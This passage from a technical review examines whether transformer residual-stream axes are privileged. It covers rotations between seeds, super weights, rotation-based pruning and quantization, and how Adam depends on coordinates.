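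For linguistic features, a large gap is almost inevitable, because the score depends only on the best axis for each feature, and a rotation can turn one axis towards whatever direction predicts that feature best. To check whether each feature needed a different rotation, De Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks at once. The scores changed by at most 0.015. But those tasks contain only 23 separate targets, and the models have at least 768 axes, so one rotation has enough axes to use a different one for each target. The comparison with other models is a harder test, because a single rotation has to produce a good match for hundreds of target units.

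They call the axes "partially canonical" because the native basis scores between a random basis and the optimal one. They note that the native basis is much closer to the optimum in image networks, and suggest that language may require a model to reuse units for many purposes. A simpler explanation is that the units of typical image networks have an activation function, while those of a residual stream do not.

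### Whether the middle layers differ

CRG's rotation had changed mostly the early layers, and Baker's had changed mostly the middle one. The supplement to the study by de Varda and colleagues gives the advantage of the native basis over random rotations at four depths:

| Target | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other models | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.0215 | 0.0196 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.0115 | 0.0109 | 0.0133 | 0.0105 |
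| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.0193 | 0.0178 | 0.0228 | 0.0085 |
| Invented words | 0.0186 | 0.0384 | 0.0282 | 0.0839 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.0130 | 0.0161 | 0.0249 | 0.0270 |
| Category membership | 0.0676 | 0.0192 | 0.0412 | 0.0227 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.0574 | 0.0460 | 0.0661 | 0.0417 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.0271 | 0.0193 | 0.0456 | 0.0330 |

All 32 values of the advantage are positive, and 28 are statistically significant. Between models, the advantage is practically the same at the first three depths and slightly smaller at the last. For the other targets, the depth at which it peaks varies, but it is never the halfway point. For category membership, the peak comes early.

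These numbers don't decide between CRG and Baker, because both looked for a rotation that makes a network sparser, while the numbers measure how much harm a random rotation does. A random rotation could do little harm to a layer that another rotation would make much sparser, or the reverse. The table also starts a quarter of the way through the network, at about the third block of a 12-block model, so it wouldn't show an effect confined to the first block.

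### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues followed the effect through training in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published many intermediate checkpoints. They compared two seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. Before training, the native basis had an average advantage of 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014, with a confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.018, so the architecture and the random starting weights contribute little, if anything. The advantage grew in all five sizes, mostly after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

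The advantage grew slowly, though the scores used to calculate it varied widely. In all but the smallest model, the native, random and optimal scores rose to a peak between steps 500 and 2,000, dropped, and then partly recovered. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found similar phases in how closely the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds matched. The probabilities became more alike early in training, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and did not occur in smaller ones.

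The scores may have fallen in every basis because the models' predictions diverged, but a second comparison by De Varda and colleagues, which used only the distances between inputs, complicates this explanation. In the two largest models, the seeds agreed increasingly on these distances even as the matching scores fell, so the models were converging on a common geometry while their individual units became less alike. The native basis's advantage over random rotations measures privilege better than the native score alone, because changes that affect all bases equally cancel out.

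### A rotation that looks random

McCann (2026) concluded in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by an essentially uniformly random rotation. This seems incompatible with partially canonical axes. McCann studied a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets are correctly nested, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

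McCann first tested sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder computes how active each learned direction is and a decoder adds up the active directions to reconstruct the activations. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed reconstructed another seed's activations poorly, and at most depths it did worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit an orthogonal matrix $R$ that maps one seed's residual stream to the other's. With $R$ applied, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

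This result shows that the two models have similar geometry, but it would also occur if the second seed had the same axes in a different order. An autoencoder trained with a feature on axis 7 would also fail when that feature is on axis 300, and Procrustes would correct the reordering. Showing that $R$ is random therefore requires examining $R$ itself.

McCann's first piece of evidence is the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix. For any orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

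$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation, the trace is close to zero, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32.00 for 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

For a reordering, the trace is the number of axes that stay in place. A random reordering leaves one axis in place on average, however many axes there are. The reordering's distance from the identity is 32.00 if no axis stays in place and 31.97 if one does, so the distance can't distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the axes.

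Because a structured matrix might lie at the same distance, McCann also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues give the angle by which $R$ turns each of its 256 planes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, detected no difference (p ≈ 1).

But eigenvalues don't show which axes are special. Applying the same rotation $S$ to both networks would destroy any alignment with the native axes and turn $R$ into $SRS^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues and trace as $R$. Both statistics would therefore be the same whether or not the networks shared a privileged basis.

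A random reordering of the axes would also pass the test. It moves axes in cycles, for example from 1 to 5 to 9 and back to 1, and a cycle of length $m$ has $m$ evenly spaced eigenvalue angles. A random reordering of 512 axes has about seven cycles on average, so the distribution of the angles differs from a uniform one by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. With McCann's sample size for a single pair of models, the test would reject a random rotation at the usual 5% level only if the difference were at least about 0.06.

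McCann's test doesn't compare the entries of $R$, which could have distinguished a reordering of the axes from a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, each row of a reordering has a single 1 and 511 zeros, while nearly all entries of a random rotation are small, with a standard deviation of 0.044.

### The nearest reordering

McCann ran one check that depends on the axes, a search for the reordering closest to $R$. The distance was 29.6, with a spread of only 0.03 across all comparisons. McCann attributes the small reduction from 32 to the search itself, which always finds some reordering closer than the identity. This is reasonable, but McCann gives no figure for random rotations.

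The distance expected for a random rotation can be estimated. A distance of 29.6 means that the 512 entries of $R$ selected by the reordering average 0.144. In a random rotation, the largest entry of each row averages about 0.135. A reordering selects one entry from each row and can't use any column twice, so the entries it selects should average no more than about 0.135. The reordering nearest to a random rotation should therefore be at least 29.8 away from it, and probably about 29.9. If the search also allowed axes to change sign, the distance would be about 29.7.

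On this estimate, $R$ is slightly closer to a reordering than expected by chance. An excess of this size would arise if five to ten of the 512 axes matched perfectly and the rest were random, or if many axes matched weakly. Applying the search to simulated random rotations would quickly check this. If the excess held up, $R$ would still be much closer to a random rotation than to a reordering, but it would differ from random in the direction that de Varda and colleagues report.

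Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a uniformly random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, most decoder directions in one had a close match in the other, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. After a random rotation of 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But an autoencoder's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates, so a rotation should affect both. The directions may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions barely moved during training.

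A rotation accounts for only part of the difference between seeds. After McCann applied $R$, the activity of individual autoencoder features in two Pythia seeds had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, up from less than 0.08. In the bracket networks, McCann also tried to align the weights by reordering heads and neurons, rescaling neurons, and rotating the heads and the residual stream. The worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, well above McCann's limit of 0.001 for a match, so the networks are not rotated copies of each other, even though they behave almost identically.

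### How both results can hold

The disagreement isn't explained by the two studies' use of mostly different models, because de Varda and colleagues' training curve includes Pythia models with 70 million parameters. At all five sizes, the native basis had a final advantage of between 0.009 and 0.017. An effect this small would leave $R$ looking almost random even in a test that compared its entries. McCann's main tests can't detect a privileged basis of any strength.

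Procrustes minimises the total squared error, so the directions in which activations vary most have the greatest influence on $R$. De Varda and colleagues instead standardise every unit and average over all of them, so each unit counts equally, however much its activation varies.

McCann's conclusion is still a good first approximation in practice. Transferring an autoencoder or a steering direction from one seed to another requires fitting a rotation, because relabelling the units is not enough. The results of de Varda and colleagues support this, since the optimal rotation matched other models far better than the native basis did.

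Networks trained from different seeds but with some shared weights are an intermediate case. When McCann gave the bracket networks identical, frozen input and output weights, the distance from the identity ranged from 9.4 to 10.7. Without shared weights, it ranged from 10.8 to 11.25, close to the random value of 11.31. The shared weights fix some directions of the stream, much as frozen early blocks did in the work of Brown and colleagues.

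Within a single training run, the distance from the identity is more informative, because units have little opportunity to swap positions. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, McCann measured a distance of 16.81 in a middle layer. By the formula for the trace, the diagonal entries of $R$ average 0.72, so most axes kept much of their early content. A network's axes may therefore be fairly stable once training is under way, even though another seed would have produced different ones.

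Both studies compare residual-stream activations, and neither shows that individual weights recur across networks. A weight in an MLP block connects a stream axis to a hidden unit, so it has a counterpart in another network only if both recur there with a similar connection between them. The best-matched stream axes of two Pythia seeds have correlations of about 0.3, so few individual weights are likely to have counterparts.

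## Rotation in pruning and quantization

Few individual weights seem to recur across separately trained networks, but compression researchers routinely rank the weights within one network by importance. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both make a model smaller but somewhat less accurate. Both work better after the activations are rotated in a way that preserves the network's function, so compression experiments show how much a weight's importance depends on the coordinates.

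### How pruning methods score a weight

Wanda, a common pruning method, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij}=\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

$X_j$ is the vector of values that input $j$ takes over some sample text, and $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is its Euclidean length. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared version, $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, which is exactly the squared error in the layer's output from removing that weight alone. A small weight with a strong input can therefore matter more than a large weight with a weak one. When several weights that feed the same output are removed, their errors can cancel or reinforce each other, so the sum of their scores only approximates the total error.

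The score depends on the basis because a rotation mixes the weights. If one input of length 1 feeds two outputs with weights 2 and 0, the squared scores are 4 and 0, and removing the second weight does not change the output. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees gives both weights a size of 1.41 and a squared score of 2, although the network computes the same function. Removing either weight then loses half the total squared score. The opposite rotation would concentrate the importance in one weight again.

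Gu and colleagues argue that rotations keep a layer's total importance fixed. This is exactly true for squared scores if the rotation acts on the layer's outputs, because such a rotation preserves the length of every column. The total of the unsquared scores can change, and in the example it rises from 2 to 2.83.

If the rotation acts on the inputs, even the squared total can change. Suppose a single output has weights 1 and 0, and only the first input is ever active, with length 1, so the total is 1. After a 45-degree rotation of the inputs, both weights and both inputs have size 0.71, so each score is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. The total falls even though the output is unchanged, because the two inputs now rise and fall together, which the scores don't account for.

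### Single weights that a model can't lose

The most extreme case of an important coordinate comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They found that removing one particular weight out of billions left the language model Llama-7B unable to write coherent text. They called it a super weight and compared its removal with that of the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

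| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The super weight is at row 3968, column 7003 of the output matrix of an early MLP. It amplifies the unusually large activation of hidden unit 7003 and adds the result to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream, where it persists through the later blocks. Removing the weight shrank this huge residual stream activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects.

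"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports super weights in several other models, with at most six in each. The three in Llama-30B all write to the same stream coordinate. The six in Phi-3-mini come from two hidden units, which both write to the same three stream coordinates. Rotating those three coordinates could merge one unit's three super weights into a single larger one, so even the number of super weights depends on the basis.

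Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the damage in five models using the original coordinates. In OLMo-1B, for instance, removing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they removed the largest weights from the MLP output matrices and saw no effect. But the original method uses spikes in activations to find super weights, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights are harmless to remove. These five models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal.

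Their main question was whether one could adapt a model by training only its super weights. They trained OLMo-1B on science questions with four possible answers:

| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Number of trained parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top 100 super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top 4,096 super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Top 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
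| Random positions in the same matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| A low-rank update of the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the super weights reduced the model to guessing, and the same happened with OLMo-7B. Training weights at random positions worked, which suggests that the collapse was caused by which weights were trained rather than by how few, although Subramanian and colleagues ran that control only once.

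Most of the trained weights can't be super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B. Smaller steps might have avoided the collapse. All runs used the same learning rate, and the same change to a weight does more harm if its input is enormous.

The experiment with neighbours, which tested whether super weights need their local context, is harder to interpret. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP gives each weight different neighbours without changing the function the MLP computes, so adjacent positions in the matrix are not a meaningful context. The most successful method was the low-rank update, which changes every weight in a matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Rotation doesn't change a matrix's rank, so this method, unlike the others, doesn't single out any coordinates.

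### One large weight in rotated coordinates

Suppose that column $j$ of an MLP output matrix contains a single large weight $w$ in row $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and that the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the stream turns the column into

$$R\,(w\,e_i)=w\,R\,e_i$$

which is $w$ times column $i$ of $R$. For $R$, take a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. In 4,096 dimensions this size is $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. The single weight $w$ becomes 4,096 weights of size $w/64$, all in column $j$.

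The squared importance of the column stays the same, because $4096\times(w/64)^2=w^2$. But each weight now holds 1/4,096 of it, and removing one changes the output by 1/64 as much as removing $w$ did. If $w$ was 64 times as large as a typical weight, each new weight is the size of a typical one and would not stand out in a ranking. The sum of the unsquared scores grows 64-fold.

Hidden unit $j$ is as important after the rotation as before it. The nonlinearity fixes the hidden axes, so all 4,096 weights still multiply that unit's activation. Switching the unit off removes the same contribution from the stream in either basis.

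In a real model, the column also contains other weights, so switching off the unit does more than remove the super weight. The exact counterpart of removing the super weight is to subtract a rank-one matrix, which connects one hidden unit to one direction in the stream:

$$R\,(W_{\text{out}}-w\,e_ie_j^\top)=RW_{\text{out}}-w\,(Re_i)\,e_j^\top$$

The left side is the matrix with the piece removed, written in rotated coordinates. The right side is the rotated matrix with the rotated piece removed. The two sides are equal, so removing this piece does the same damage in any basis. The piece is one number in the native basis and 4,096 numbers in the rotated one.

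Even so, one number suffices in the native basis, which is surprising because the largest coordinate of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is only about 6% of the direction's length. A direction is unlikely to lie almost entirely along one axis of the residual stream by chance. Nothing in the architecture explains this alignment, so super weights are evidence that training favours the stream's native axes, at least for a few very large activations.

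One can also describe these activations without coordinates. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) approximates parts of the network by matrices and traces tokens with very large activations to a leading singular vector of such a matrix. A singular vector rotates along with the coordinates, so someone who had only the rotated weights could find the same direction by computing the singular vector, but not by looking for the largest weight.

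### Rotations that flatten weights before quantization

With three bits per weight, only eight values are available. If the weights that share a scale lie between −1 and 1, evenly spaced values can be 0.29 apart. If those weights also include an outlier of 16, the values must be 2.43 apart to cover the whole range, so every other weight loses precision and rounds to either −1 or 1.43.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by storing the super weight separately and clipping the other outliers before rounding. The alternative is to rotate the outliers away. Two earlier methods, QuIP and QuaRot, introduced such rotations, and Sung, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *RSQ*, build on them in three steps:

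1. Rotate the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix that has random signs, and absorb the rotation into the weights.
2. Give more weight to errors on tokens that receive a lot of attention.
3. Round the weights column by column with an existing method, GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for each rounding error.

They compared this with GPTQ alone and with QuaRot, which here means rotation followed by GPTQ. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks at three bits per weight:

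| Model | Original | GPTQ | Rotation and GPTQ | *RSQ* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 69.7% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 72.7% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.1% | 58.0% | 69.2% | 69.6% |

Rotation alone recovers about two thirds to five sixths of the accuracy that GPTQ loses, while the attention weighting adds less than two points. At four bits, the rotated LLaMA model scores 68.1%, close to the original. Two bits are too few even after rotation, with a perplexity of 22.7 for QuaRot and 16.3 for *RSQ*, compared with 8.3 for the original.

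The rotation isn't fitted to the network, so these results also serve as a random-rotation control. The rotation removes outliers and makes rounding more accurate, so the native basis of the residual stream is unusual, and many of the outliers in the weights must line up with its axes. This alignment makes quantization harder, because quantization works best in a basis without outliers.

### Rotations that concentrate importance before pruning

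Pruning needs the opposite. The more importance a few weights hold, the less damage there is in removing the rest. Gu and colleagues therefore search for rotations that concentrate it. They divide the squared importance scores in a row or column by their sum, which gives shares $p_{ij}$, and minimise the entropy

$$-\sum p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

The entropy is 1.39 when four weights have equal shares and 0 when one weight has the entire share. Since the shares always add up to 1, the search can't lower the entropy just by shrinking the scores, which was a risk with Baker's sparsity score. The search starts from the identity matrix and fits one rotation of the stream and one of the attention values for each transformer block. Any standard pruning method can then remove the weights.

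Gu and colleagues tested two patterns. The first removes half of all weights. The second removes two out of every four neighbouring weights, which is more restrictive but runs faster on current chips. These are the perplexities with SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate:

| Model | Unpruned | Half removed | Half removed, rotated | Two of four removed | Two of four removed, rotated |
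| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 5.95 | 6.94 | 6.38 | 9.71 | 7.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 9.57 | 7.60 | 17.67 | 10.01 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.86 | 5.99 | 4.61 | 10.97 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 | 4.94 | 4.78 | 7.19 | 5.85 |

Rotation helped in every case, and accuracy mostly improved too. For LLaMA3-8B with two of every four weights removed, rotation raised accuracy from 56% to 66%, compared with 73% before pruning. Gu and colleagues report even larger gains for pruning by weight size alone, but their unrotated results for LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B are identical in every digit, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

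Most of the gain for LLaMA3-8B came in the first 100 of the search's 2,000 steps, which reduced entropy by 13% and perplexity from 9.57 to 7.70. The remaining steps lowered perplexity only to 7.60, and accuracy fell slightly. The native basis is therefore not even a local optimum for concentrating importance.

A fitted rotation can create zeros in pure noise, as with Baker's search, and Gu and colleagues didn't run their method on an untrained model. But this effect probably explains little of the improvement. A rotation of LLaMA3-8B's residual stream has about 8.4 million angles, and each block has roughly 220 million weights, so fitting the angles can guarantee zeros in only about 4% of a block's weights.

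The rotated model also has the advantage of being larger. Each block has its own rotation, which requires extra matrices between blocks, as in *SliceGPT*. For LLaMA3-8B, these matrices add about 0.5 billion parameters, or 6.7% of the original model. With them, removing two of every four weights speeds up the model by a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.33.

### Removing whole directions

One can also remove entire axes, which leaves smaller matrices without scattered zeros. Ning and Rangaraju did this in the image classifier that they had built with a rotation-invariant activation function. They rotated each layer so that its first axis carried as much of the activation as possible, the second axis as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. Then they removed the weakest axes. The comparison includes an ordinary ReLU network, which they pruned only in its native basis:

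| Parameters removed | ReLU, native | Rotation-invariant, native | Rotation-invariant, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, before retraining | 50.5% | 58.4% | 89.0% |
| 70%, before retraining | 18.6% | 10.0% | 85.1% |
| 50%, after retraining | 92.9% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 70%, after retraining | 92.3% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| 95%, after retraining | 84.6% | 50.4% | 64.6% |

Before retraining, the pruned classifier works with the rotation but performs at chance on the ten classes without it. After retraining, the ReLU network is more accurate at every pruning level, partly because it started 4.5 points higher. Ning and Rangaraju got better results when they let the number of removed axes vary between layers. By dropping every axis with less than 5% of the strongest axis's importance, they removed 91% of the parameters and kept an accuracy of 89.2%. They didn't try this rule on the ReLU network,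 so the result doesn't show that such strong compression requires rotation.

The ReLU network has a privileged basis by architecture, yet when half its parameters were removed, it held up no better before retraining than the rotation-invariant network did in its native basis. An activation function that acts on single units evidently doesn't ensure that a few of those units account for most of the importance. The networks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about ReLU itself.

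In language models, researchers can remove directions from the residual stream without changing the activation function. *SliceGPT* removes those along which the stream activations are smallest. If the columns of $U$ are the removed directions and $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over stream vectors $x$, it minimises $\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top CU)$, the discarded activity. Thrash and colleagues object that a small activation may still have a large effect on the output. They estimate this sensitivity with a second matrix $H$ and minimise

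$$\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top CU\;U^\top HU)$$

A direction is now safe to remove if it carries little activity or if later layers barely respond to it. Minimising the objective exactly is slow, so the method computes candidates from the eigenvectors of $\tau C+\tau^{-1}H$ for five values of $\tau$ and keeps the best one.

They tested five models and removed 10% to 30% of the residual stream's dimensions. Perplexity was lower than with *SliceGPT* in every case, and accuracy was higher in almost all of them. With 30% removed, Llama-3.2-3B had a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 with *SliceGPT* and 11.8 for the original model. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than with *SliceGPT*, at 49.4% compared with 47.4%, while the original model's was 60.6%.

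Thrash and colleagues also compared four methods that remove parts of the attention and MLP blocks of Llama-3.1-8B without rotating. With 30% removed, the best of these reached 51.2%, while *SliceGPT* reached 54.0% and the new method 55.7%. They warn that the removal percentages leave out the parameters that the rotations add, so this comparison favours the rotated models.

### Importance and interpretability

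*RSQ* and *DenoiseRotator* both start with rotations that leave the model's outputs unchanged. *RSQ* spreads importance across the weights and *DenoiseRotator* concentrates it, yet both compress LLaMA3-8B models better than the same methods do in the native basis. The ranking of single weights by importance therefore depends partly on the basis. A weight can rank at the top in one basis and have no counterpart in another, although the rank-one piece it belongs to is equally important in both.

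Better compression is also no evidence that the new axes are more interpretable, and none of these studies examined what the axes respond to. The Hadamard rotation, the clearest counterexample, improves quantization by making every new stream axis an equal mixture of all 4,096 old ones. This would hide any clear meaning the old axes had.

Pruning directions doesn't identify meaningful axes either. In the formula of Thrash and colleagues, replacing $U$ with $UQ$, for any rotation $Q$ among the removed directions, doesn't change the result. The formula determines which subspace to remove and which to keep, but not the axes within either one. Even if a model needs only 70% of its stream dimensions for most of its work, we still wouldn't know which directions in that 70% correspond to features.

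*DenoiseRotator* does pick out particular axes, since rotating them again would generally change the entropy. Having fewer important weights may leave fewer connections to trace, as Baker originally hoped. But the search favors any rotation that concentrates importance in fewer weights, whether or not the resulting axes separate one feature from another.

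## How training makes some coordinates special

The activations that super weights produce lie almost entirely along single axes of the residual stream, although the architecture gives the stream no preferred direction. Language models usually start from normally distributed random weights, which have no preferred direction either. The optimiser is therefore the most likely cause of the alignment.

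Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a random batch of examples and moves the weights against it, using the same step size for every weight. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, gives each weight its own step size. Rotating the parameters therefore changes the course of training under Adam but not under SGD.

### Gradient descent commutes with rotation and Adam does not

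Let $w$ be the parameter vector, $L(w)$ the training error and $g$ its gradient. With step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$w' = w-\eta g$$

Now store the rotated vector $z=Rw$ instead. The error as a function of $z$ is $L(R^\top z)$, and by the chain rule its gradient is $Rg$. The step becomes

$$z' = z-\eta Rg = R(w-\eta g) = Rw'$$

The new point is the old one rotated, and this holds at every later step if the batches are the same. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, extends this to momentum, where each step is a fixed weighted sum of past gradients.

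Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_i$ of its gradients and $v_i$ of its squared gradients. Its step is

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The argument for gradient descent fails at the squaring, because squaring each entry and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

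Take two weights with the error $L=2w_1^2+\tfrac12w_2^2$, starting at $(1,1)$, where the gradient is $(4,1)$. Let $\eta$ be 0.1. At Adam's first step, $m_i$ is the gradient (after a standard correction) and $\sqrt{v_i}$ is its size, so every weight moves by 0.1 however large its gradient is. A 45-degree rotation turns the gradient into $(2.12, 3.54)$. Computing the step there and rotating it back gives:

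| Optimiser | Step in native coordinates | Step in rotated coordinates, rotated back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (−0.40, −0.10) | (−0.40, −0.10) |
| Adam | (−0.10, −0.10) | (−0.14, 0) |

Adam's step in native coordinates points straight at the minimum, $(0,0)$. In rotated coordinates, Adam's step doesn't change the second weight.

Adam commutes with reordering the weights and flipping their signs, because it squares each gradient entry separately and the square doesn't depend on the sign. It therefore singles out a set of axes, but not their order or which direction along each is positive.

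The rotations of the residual stream that a transformer's weights can absorb are special cases of $R$. So if training starts from normally distributed weights, SGD is as likely to arrive at a given network as at any rotated copy of it, and on average no stream axis can be special. (The learned scales of RMSNorm are an exception, since they could single out axes even under SGD.)

### Extreme values in the residual stream

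Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for such special axes in 2023 by measuring kurtosis, which reveals extreme values. In native coordinates, the residual stream's activations had far higher kurtosis than a normal distribution. Randomly rotating the activations lowered their kurtosis to about that of a normal distribution. They then tested LayerNorm and limited numerical precision, which also act on single coordinates, and neither explained the effect. This left Adam as the most likely cause, though only by elimination.

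A year later, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested Adam directly in the LessWrong post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained small language models with Adam and with SGD and compared the kurtosis of the residual stream. It was high with Adam and close to that of a normal distribution with SGD, as the symmetry argument predicts.

Both results are about activations. Switching from Adam to SGD also removes both the adaptive step size and the dependence on axes. Singh describes an optimiser called scalar-Adam that separates the two. It divides every weight's step by the same number, computed from the average squared gradient, so the step size still adapts but the optimiser commutes with rotation. If scalar-Adam also produced a residual stream with normal kurtosis, the separate rescaling of each weight would have to be the cause of Adam's abnormal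 kurtosis.

### Two copies of the same network

Singh used scalar-Adam in a different experiment, on attention heads. Rotating a head's query and key weights together doesn't change what the head computes, so two copies of a network can start from different weights that compute the same function. Singh trained such pairs of two-layer transformers, with four heads per layer, on addition modulo 47, giving both copies the same data in the same order. For comparison, another copy started from the original weights perturbed by $10^{-7}$.

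With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated copies differed no more than the perturbation alone would explain. With Adam, they differed after a single step by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed copy did. By the end of training, their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. A rotation inside the head doesn't change this product, so Adam had learned different heads rather than the same heads in different coordinates.

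When starting weights are normally distributed, the two copies' starting points are equally likely, so Adam does equally well in either basis when averaged over many starts. The coordinates inside a head have no meaning at the start, but they still affect where Adam ends up.

This difference matters when comparing networks. On a text task, Singh rotated one of two copies trained with Adam to match the other as well as possible, then averaged their weights. The averaged network's error was 0.052 nats higher than the mean error of the two copies. Averaging barely raised the error for optimisers that commute with rotation, and it did not raise the error for Adam when the copies had shared a short initial stretch of training.

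Adam's dependence on axes explains only part of how it differs from SGD. In another of Singh's tasks, the optimiser had to recover a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The relative error was 0.570 with Adam and 0.201 with scalar-Adam. Singh then tested a version of Adam in which the entries in each row share a scale. This version commutes with the relevant rotations but still treats rows differently, and its error was 0.461. Breaking the rotational symmetry therefore accounts for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

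### Training with Adam in rotated coordinates

If Adam depends on the axes, one can ask whether the native ones are any good for it. Maes and colleagues tested this by rotating the coordinates in which Adam works:

1. Compute the gradient in native coordinates as usual.
2. Rotate it and pass it to Adam.
3. Rotate Adam's step back and apply it to the weights.

With Adam, randomly rotating the entire parameter vector slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small image transformer by 96%, but barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. With SGD, rotation made no difference to the training curve, which confirms that rotation itself does not harm training.

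Rotations did less damage when they mixed fewer weights. Rotations within each layer were less harmful than global ones, and rotations among the weights leaving one input neuron were less harmful still. Rotating only the weights entering one output neuron caused no significant slowdown in any of the three networks, and GPT-2 improved slightly.

The damage seems to come from averaging across weights. In the two-weight example, the gradient's entries differ by a factor of 4 in native coordinates and by a factor of 1.7 after the rotation. When a rotation mixes hundreds of weights, the averages $v_i$ become more alike, and Adam's steps approach those of an optimiser with one shared scale. Maes and colleagues saw the spread of $v_i$ narrow in GPT-2 after global rotation.

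In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, each output neuron has one incoming weight per stream coordinate, so rotating a neuron's incoming weights mixes the stream's axes. Because this rotation is harmless, Adam apparently doesn't need those axes to train quickly, even though it produces extreme values along them.

When Maes and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, rotating the embedding weights slowed training the most, but the slowdown became unnoticeable when they mixed only weights belonging to the same token. They suspect this is because rare tokens seldom receive gradients. Adam compensates by taking larger steps for these tokens, but it can't do this once their weights are mixed with common tokens' weights. So Adam benefits from keeping tokens apart, but not from the particular residual stream coordinates that describe each token. Value matrices are an exception,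 since rotating them slowed training about as much even when the mixing was confined to single output neurons.

Maes and colleagues found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster in a rotated basis chosen from the gradient than in the native basis. They decomposed each layer's gradient matrix as $G=USV^\top$, ran Adam on the coordinates $U^\top GV$, and updated the decomposition every few hundred steps.

### Curvature that concentrates on a few weights

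The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how much the gradient of weight $i$ changes when weight $j$ changes. For the two-weight error above, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{in native coordinates and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{after the rotation.}$$

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the error curves most steeply along the leading ones. In this example, the eigenvectors lie along the native axes, so an optimiser that rescales each weight separately can make the curvature equal in both directions by dividing the first row by 4. After the rotation, both diagonal entries are 2.5, and dividing each row by its diagonal entry leaves the curvature four times as large in one direction as in the other.

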